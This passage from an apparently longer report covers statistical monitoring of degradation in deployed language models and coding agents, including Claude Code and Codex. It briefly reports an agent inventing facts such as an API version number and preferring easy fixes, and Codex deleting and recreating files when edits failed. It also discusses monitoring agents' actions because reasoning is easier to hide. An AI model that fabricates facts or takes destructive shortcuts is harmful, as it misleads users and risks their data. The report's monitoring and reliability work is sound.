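That drop may not mean the model reasoned less. A model that writes three 700-character blocks between its actions reasons as much as one that writes a single 2,100-character block, but its median block is only a third as long. Adaptive thinking could have split the reasoning into shorter blocks in this way. According to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), turning it off in Opus 4.6 also turns off reasoning between tool calls. Total reasoning per task would show whether the model reasoned less, but Vanik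 does not report it.

After a user sent in five problem sessions, Cherny found that every request had used high effort. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as the version number of a payment service's API, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. This is the most direct evidence in the case that missing reasoning and errors go together, but the missing reasoning gave no advance warning because the errors occurred on the same turns. Cherny did not say how often the model had skipped reasoning and still been right.

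The user turned off adaptive thinking, as Cherny suggested, and reported equally poor results, while another user said it helped enormously. *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Laurenzo had found that no combination of effort settings stopped the agent from preferring easy fixes. The postmortem does not list a fault in adaptive thinking. *Thinking Depth Regression* suggests that the 26 March bug might have produced the same symptoms, but that bug deleted old reasoning from later requests, which would not obviously stop the model from producing new reasoning.

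No independent re-analysis of Vanik's logs appears to exist. The closest check is *Claude Code EAP Report* (Christie, 2026), which used another user's logs to compare 1,900 tasks done with Opus 4.5 and 937 done with Opus 4.6, between 5 December and 16 February.

| Measure | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with visible reasoning | 75% | 59% |
| Average reasoning when used (characters) | 2,578 | 4,067 |
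| Share of tool calls spent on research | 28.3% | 35.1% |
| Share of tool calls spent on implementation | 27.0% | 17.5% |
| Failed tasks | 12.0% | 5.4% |

The newer model reasoned on fewer tasks but did more research and failed less often. It skipped reasoning on 57% of trivial tasks but only 6% of complex ones, and the average amount of reasoning across all tasks rose by about a quarter. Unprompted self-corrections also rose, from 1.8% to 3.5%. Christie counts this as an improvement, but Vanik treats a similar doubling in reversals as a symptom of decline.

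Christie's comparison is also limited because it covers one user and only 13 days of Opus 4.6 data, the kinds of task differed, and another Claude model judged which tasks had failed. It ends on the first day of the week in which Vanik's ratio reached 2.8, so it cannot rule out a later decline. But the comparison makes it unlikely that Opus 4.6 always read less before editing, and it shows that reasoning on fewer tasks does not necessarily mean less careful work.

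Reads per edit is therefore a poor gauge of how much a model reasons. Even in Vanik's own data, the estimated length of a reasoning block stayed at about 600 characters in March, while reads per edit fell from 2.5 in the week of 2 March to 1.6 in the week of 30 March. The bug could have contributed to this difference, since it made the agent lose its earlier reasoning without necessarily shortening the new reasoning. Monitoring the agent's actions might catch such a fault when measuring only the length of its reasoning could miss it.

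Actions are also harder to hide than reasoning, because an agent has to call a tool on the user's machine to read or edit a file there. This makes it useful to monitor edits to files the agent hasn't read, provided that the monitor includes reads by subagents and compares similar tasks. Counts of reversal phrases such as "oh wait" are less dependable. The 25-word limit between tool calls left the agent little room for such phrases, so it could have lowered the count while the quality of the code fell.

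### Whether reasoning changed first

This case gives little support to Ruiz's claim that reasoning deteriorates long before meaning shifts. The estimated length of reasoning and the number of reads per edit both fell in February, but Vanik gives the length only for periods of several days or weeks, so it is unknown which fell first. The logs also contain no repeated prompts that could reveal a shift in meaning, and no regular measure of whether the code worked. The interruptions and complaints show when the user became dissatisfied, which may have been well after the work got worse.

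The postmortem gives clearer evidence about causes than about timing. The lower effort setting reduced reasoning, the bug removed earlier reasoning, and the length limit restricted what the agent could write between actions. Each change could harm the work as soon as it took effect.

Anthropic has records it could use to test the February signal properly. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, including how often they succeeded. Anthropic could calculate weekly reads per edit in these sessions, separately for each model and type of task. This would show whether the fall went beyond one user and whether success rates fell at the same time, later or not at all.

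## Setting an alarm: sample sizes, thresholds and false alarms

Any of these measurements can trigger an alarm once it has a threshold. A strict threshold misses real declines, and a loose one raises false alarms. How severe this trade-off is depends on the number of answers used for each measurement.

### What 50 tasks a day can show

Marginlab tests Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of programming problems taken from real software projects. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the company built the tracker in response to Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem. The tests run in the program that customers use, so they can reveal faults in the harness as well as in the model.

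The standard error measures how far chance typically moves a score, and Anthropic encourages researchers to report it with every evaluation result. For a pass rate p over n independent runs, it is √(p(1 − p) / n). At a pass rate of 56% over 50 runs, this gives

√(0.56 × 0.44 / 50) = 0.070

About 95% of an unchanged model's scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of its true rate, so one day's score has to move by about 14 points to stand out. A real 14-point drop would reach that threshold only about half the time, because chance raises the score as often as it lowers it. The drop has to be 2.8 standard errors, or about 20 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

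| Runs | Change that stands out (points) | Drop detected 80% of the time (points) | The same, if the baseline has equally many runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 13.8 | 19.7 | 27.8 |
| 350 (one week) | 5.2 | 7.4 | 10.5 |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 3,000 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

The tracker's own thresholds for 350 and 1,400 runs are slightly lower, at 4.8 and 2.3 points.

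In late January 2026, the tracker showed a pass rate of 54% over 655 runs, compared with a baseline of 58%, and labelled the drop statistically significant. If the baseline is exact, the standard error is 1.9 points and the drop is 2.1 standard errors (p ≈ 0.04). But the baseline is also a measurement, as a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News objected. If it came from another 655 runs, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points and the drop is only 1.5 standard errors (p ≈ 0.14). Detecting a drop from 58% to 54% with 80% probability takes about 1,200 runs if the baseline is exact, or about 2,400 runs before and 2,400 after if the baseline is measured too.

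In the same discussion, a co-author of the original SWE-bench test recommended running 300 tasks five to ten times a day, which would reduce the daily threshold to about two points. Marginlab has said that 50 tasks cost $100–150 in API fees. At that rate, running 300 tasks ten times would cost $6,000–9,000 a day.

Thariq, of Anthropic's Claude Code team, responded that a fault in the harness had appeared on 26 January and that the company had reversed it on 28 January. This confirms that there was a fault, but not that the tracker detected it. A four-point drop over 655 runs means about 26 fewer passes. Two days contribute only 100 runs, so for the fault to explain the whole drop, the pass rate on those days would have had to fall by about 26 points. The daily scores could show whether it fell that far.

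Commenters also suggested ways to make such a tracker more informative. Running a fixed version of Claude Code alongside the current one would help separate changes in the harness from changes on the server. Testing a weaker model on the same tasks would show what results to expect if the provider secretly substituted one. Tests at several times of day could reveal effects of heavy traffic. The tester should also disguise the account, because a provider that recognises the daily test could give it better service than ordinary customers.

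### Comparing the same questions

The formula for the standard error overstates the noise if the tester repeats the same tasks. Suppose Claude Code always solves 18 of the 50 tasks, never solves 12, and has an even chance on the other 20. It still passes 56% on average, but only 20 tasks vary, so the standard error falls from 7.0 to 4.5 points and the daily threshold from 13.8 to 8.8. In this example, the January drop would be about 2.3 standard errors even if the baseline were equally uncertain. Results for each task would therefore be better evidence of whether the drop was real than the overall percentage is. The added precision applies only to conclusions about those 50 tasks, since performance on others might have changed differently.

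For questions with a fixed right answer, *When LLMs get significantly worse* recommends the exact one-sided McNemar test, which uses only the questions where the model's answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the model has not become worse, a change from right to wrong is no more likely than the reverse. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, 40 answers change from right to wrong and 20 change from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by two percentage points. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of at least 40 of the 60 changes being for the worse would be about 0.7%. A test that compared two overall accuracies of around 80%, without matching the answers question by question, would give about 13%, which is too high to be good evidence of a decline.

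The paper reports that the test can detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3% on large benchmarks. For graded scores, it uses a permutation test, which works better than first reducing each score to pass or fail.

### Rare faults and false alarms

Even a sensitive test can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a service is degraded on 1% of days, and a monitor detects 80% of those days but also raises a false alarm on 5% of good days. In 10,000 days, it raises 80 correct alarms on the 100 bad days and 495 false ones on the 9,900 good days, so only 14% of its alarms are correct. If the false-alarm rate is 0.5% instead, there are about 50 false alarms and 62% of all alarms are correct.

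A stricter threshold also reduces sensitivity. With the same amount of data and roughly normal scores, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would reduce sensitivity from 80% to about 46%, and 48% of alarms would be correct. Keeping sensitivity at 80% would take nearly twice as many samples.

The right threshold also depends on whether there has just been a release. If one release in five makes a service worse, 80% of the alarms that the first monitor raises on release days are correct, given its 5% false-alarm rate. A provider can therefore use a looser threshold immediately after a release and a stricter one in weeks without releases. An outside customer often doesn't know when releases happen, but a cheap test for changes can provide part of that information.

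These calculations require a measured false-alarm rate, which a provider can get by running the monitor on healthy data, as De Negri and colleagues did.

### Many prompts and repeated checks

A panel of 100 prompts, each tested at the 5% level, would produce five false alarms per round on average. If the prompts varied independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 100 prompts and a 5% limit for the whole panel, a prompt needs a p-value below 0.0005 to raise an alarm. In the earlier example about blood-pressure tablets, the fall from 16 to 9 answers recommending a doctor (p ≈ 0.048) would not raise an alarm, but the fall from 16 to 3 would.

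The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged prompts, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0005, the second with 0.001, the third with 0.0015, and so on. The method flags every prompt up to the last one that passes. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0009, 0.0013 and 0.004, and no later one passes, the method flags three prompts, while Bonferroni would flag only the first.

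This suits an investigation that needs a list of affected subjects. For an alarm that wakes an engineer, the chance of any false alarm matters more. The tester can also divide the error budget unequally, for example by giving half of it to ten safety prompts and half to the other ninety. Each safety prompt then has a threshold of 0.0025 and each of the others about 0.0003. The tester must choose the division before seeing the results, or the prompts that happened to change will get the higher thresholds.

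Repeated checks cause a similar problem. Someone who adds each day's results to a growing sample and tests it at the 5% level every day has about a 25% chance of a false alarm within 20 days. This is lower than for 20 independent tests because the daily tests share data, but it is still about five times the intended rate.

"Anytime-valid" methods keep the total false-alarm rate below a limit no matter how often someone checks. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tests one on systems that retrieve documents before answering. Its monitor checks whether the rate at which the system misses the right answer has risen above a threshold, such as 10%, so it can ignore harmless changes. In replays of benchmark questions with Qwen2.5 models and a 5% limit on false alarms, it raised an alarm for every harmful shift within 5,000 queries and for none of the benign ones. A version that chose its threshold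 after seeing the outcomes raised false alarms at three times the limit.

That comes closer to detecting degradation than most tests described so far, but it only works if someone has checked the outcomes. A provider that doesn't know the correct answers to its users' questions would need a panel of questions with known answers or a reliable judge.

### Adding up small deviations

A daily threshold ignores everything below it, so a service can score slightly worse every day for weeks without an alarm. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up these small deviations:

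Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is how far the day's score is below the baseline, in standard deviations. The allowance k absorbs ordinary variation, and the maximum prevents earlier good days from hiding a later decline. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h.

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, nine days might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
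| x | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.1 |

The alarm comes on day 9, though no single day is as much as two standard deviations below the baseline. If scores are normal and independent, these settings detect a lasting drop of one standard deviation in about 10 days on average. A rule that requires a single day at least three standard deviations below the baseline takes about 44 days. The CUSUM chart also raises fewer false alarms, about one every 930 days compared with one every 740. The single-day rule is slightly faster for a sudden drop of three standard deviations, which it detects in about two days, so it is useful to run both.

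CUSUM cannot make up for a very small sample. At 50 tasks a day, Marginlab's four-point drop is only about 0.6 standard deviations, and the chart above would need about four weeks to detect it. Setting k to half the expected drop, as is usual, shortens the delay by only a few days at the same false-alarm rate. With 200 tasks a day and the original settings, the average delay would be about eight days.

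The method is also sensitive to errors in the baseline, because it adds the same error every day. A baseline averaged over ten days typically misses the true mean by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. If the baseline is too high by that much, a healthy service will set off a false alarm about every three months instead of every two and a half years. A longer baseline period reduces this error enough to justify the delay. The tester should also measure the baseline again after any accepted change.

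*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies CUSUM within a single response to find the token at which a model starts making things up. It uses RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported passages, with 2,700 responses in the test set. In the ideal version, each token adds to the running score the logarithm of how many times likelier its measured features are in an invented passage than in a faithful one.

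In theory, the average detection delay is at least approximately ln γ / D tokens, where D is the average evidence from each invented token and the monitor is allowed one false alarm per γ healthy tokens. Itkin estimates D at 3.5, so allowing one false alarm per 100 healthy tokens gives a lower limit of 4.6 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

The two fastest detectors caught only 24% and 30% of onsets, with delays of 11.5 and 13.4 tokens for those they caught. A slower detector that judged each token separately caught 40%, with a delay of about 18 tokens. The allowed rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens is also high, because a typical response in the data has about 120 tokens, which means roughly one false alarm per healthy response. Limiting false alarms to 1% of healthy responses would require a per-token rate about a hundred times lower, and the detectors would catch fewer onsets.

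Itkin also found that the fastest detector needed 19 fewer tokens than a simple linear one. About 13 of those came from scoring each token better and 4.5 from adding up the scores. This suggests that a provider should improve the prompts and judges in its panel before refining the alarm rule, though daily monitoring may differ.

According to Itkin, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that change-point methods of this kind should become standard for deployed models. A simpler alternative is to require several bad measurements in a row. De Negri and colleagues tried this within responses by requiring 16 or 64 consecutive flagged tokens. This let them lower the threshold for flagging each token under the same limit on false alarms, but the first alarm came no earlier because it had to wait for the full run of flagged tokens.

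### Combining the three signals

Shifts in meaning, disagreement between formats and faults in reasoning could support each other. Suppose each signal catches 60% of bad days, has a 5% false-alarm rate, and errs independently of the others. A monitor that fires when at least two signals agree has a false-alarm rate of

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

and a sensitivity of

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 65%

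Both figures are better than any single signal's. If 1% of days are bad, 47% of the combined alarms are right, compared with 11% for a single signal.

The calculation holds only if the three signals are independent, which is unlikely here because they may all come from the same prompts, hour and judge model. A harmless instruction to answer more briefly could change how a judge groups the answers, reduce agreement between formats and shorten the reasoning on the same day. If such a shared cause sets off all three signals on 2% of healthy days, while each signal still has a 5% false-alarm rate overall, the combined false-alarm rate rises from 0.7% to about 2.3%, and only about 22% of alarms are correct. If the signals always fired together, the rule would be no better than a single signal and would cost three times as much to run.

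Using separate prompts and judges for each signal would reduce the overlap, but a provider should still measure the combined rule's false-alarm rate directly. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.7% a day would take more than 400 healthy days without an alarm. Repeated runs on an unchanged model can replace much of the waiting, but they do not reproduce every traffic pattern or harmless update.

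A two-of-three rule also misses any fault that affects only one signal. The flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the content of its answers, but there is no obvious reason it would have affected agreement between formats or the logical steps in maths problems. Safety prompts should therefore be able to raise an alarm on their own.

### From alarm to action

Chauvin and colleagues' idea of using a cheap test to trigger more thorough ones can apply to all three signals. Each stage of the following scheme uses methods described earlier, but no published study appears to have tested the scheme as a whole.

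| Stage | What runs | When | If it raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change test | Log probability tracking, or prompts with tied answers | Every hour | Run the panels immediately |
| Meaning and format panels | New answers compared with stored ones, with separate results for safety prompts | Every day, after every release and after a change alarm | Review the reasoning, or go straight to a person if a safety prompt has changed |
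| Reasoning review | Step checking, loop counts and records of agents' actions | After a panel alarm, and regularly on a small sample | Ask a person to compare old and new examples |
| Decision | A person with access to the release history | After a confirmed or serious alarm | Roll back, restrict the service or accept the change and set a new baseline |

A change test of the API cannot detect faults in the harness, such as those in Claude Code in early 2026, so the panels need their own schedule. For an agent, the daily panel should include complete tasks run in the version of the program that customers use, and some sessions that resume after a long break.

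Each stage should collect new answers. If the second stage only re-analyses the sample that triggered the first, the same chance fluctuation can pass both. Adding a stage also lowers sensitivity. If the first stage detects 90% of faults and the second confirms 80% of those, together they detect 72%. The scheduled panels detect some of the faults that the two stages miss.

At the earlier estimate of $120 per round, checking the panel's reasoning chains every day would cost about $44,000 a year, compared with about $2,200 for checking them one day in twenty.

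A rollback is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds C / (C + H), where C is the harm done by an unnecessary rollback and H is the harm done by leaving a real fault in place. If C and H are equal, the threshold is 50%. If H is 20 times C, the threshold is about 5%, and even the alarm that is right only 14% of the time would justify a rollback. If the suspected fault is a minor change in style, the same alarm would justify only more tests.

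A customer usually can't roll back a provider's model, but can pin the version where the provider allows it, switch to another host or model, or send risky tasks to a person until test results return to normal.

### Complaints as a signal

Users can notice faults that no panel covers, but they can also perceive faults that do not exist. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, November 2026) reported a poll on Gemini with more than 1,200 votes. Over 60% of respondents said Gemini had become worse in recent months, just under 20% said it had not, and 14.6% were unsure.

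With a random sample of that size, chance would move the result by only about three points. But these readers chose to vote, and people annoyed with Gemini are more likely to do so. The poll also has no baseline. If 55% of such voters would say the same in an ordinary month, 60% is little evidence of degradation.

Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. In the front-page Hacker News discussion, a developer of another AI product described announcing improvements before they had gone live and immediately receiving praise for the restored performance. Users' projects also grow, their conversations get longer, and their expectations rise.

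However, Willison was writing about one of the infrastructure faults of August 2025, and in that case the complaints were right. Anthropic confirmed that the complaints about Claude Code in early 2026 also had real causes.

OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes an investigation, with mixed results, into complaints about its coding agent Codex. The complaints had increased around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025, although neither the company's main product metrics nor its employees' own use showed an immediate problem. OpenAI moved all employees to the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off. It also improved Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that processed it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a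 day.

OpenAI found several small causes rather than one large one. Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse results on some older machines, and a model that predicted whether users would return gave some support to this. OpenAI removed those machines. More sessions were also using compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance fell with each additional compaction. When Codex could not apply an edit, it sometimes deleted the file and tried to recreate it, which was risky if interrupted halfway.

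A bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose had also made some answers switch language mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Such a fault would appear in a daily test of 50 tasks at most about once every eight days, and it would probably not show up in the pass rate. A single user report of an English answer that turns into Korean would give engineers nearly all the information they need.

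Complaints are most useful when they describe a specific fault and include the conversation. A provider can use a CUSUM chart to track these reports per thousand sessions, separately for each symptom, version and type of hardware. It should expect jumps after news stories or changes to the feedback button. General complaints that a model has become "dumber" are weaker evidence, but they can justify running the panels. If a jump in complaints raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 10%, the probability that a panel alarm with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate is correct rises from 14% to 64%.

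Providers' notices can also prompt customers to run their tests, though the notices may contain little detail. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on its status page on 27 October, initially listed three affected API services and otherwise said only that the company was investigating a potential issue.

### Legal duties to monitor

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan. Article 26 will require organisations that use these systems to monitor their operation, and Article 73 will require providers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products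 covered by EU safety law. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate them and to track and report serious incidents. The Act defines these incidents by outcomes such as death, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights, so a decline in the quality of a coding agent would not normally count. None of these articles sets a sample size, a detection delay or a false-alarm rate.
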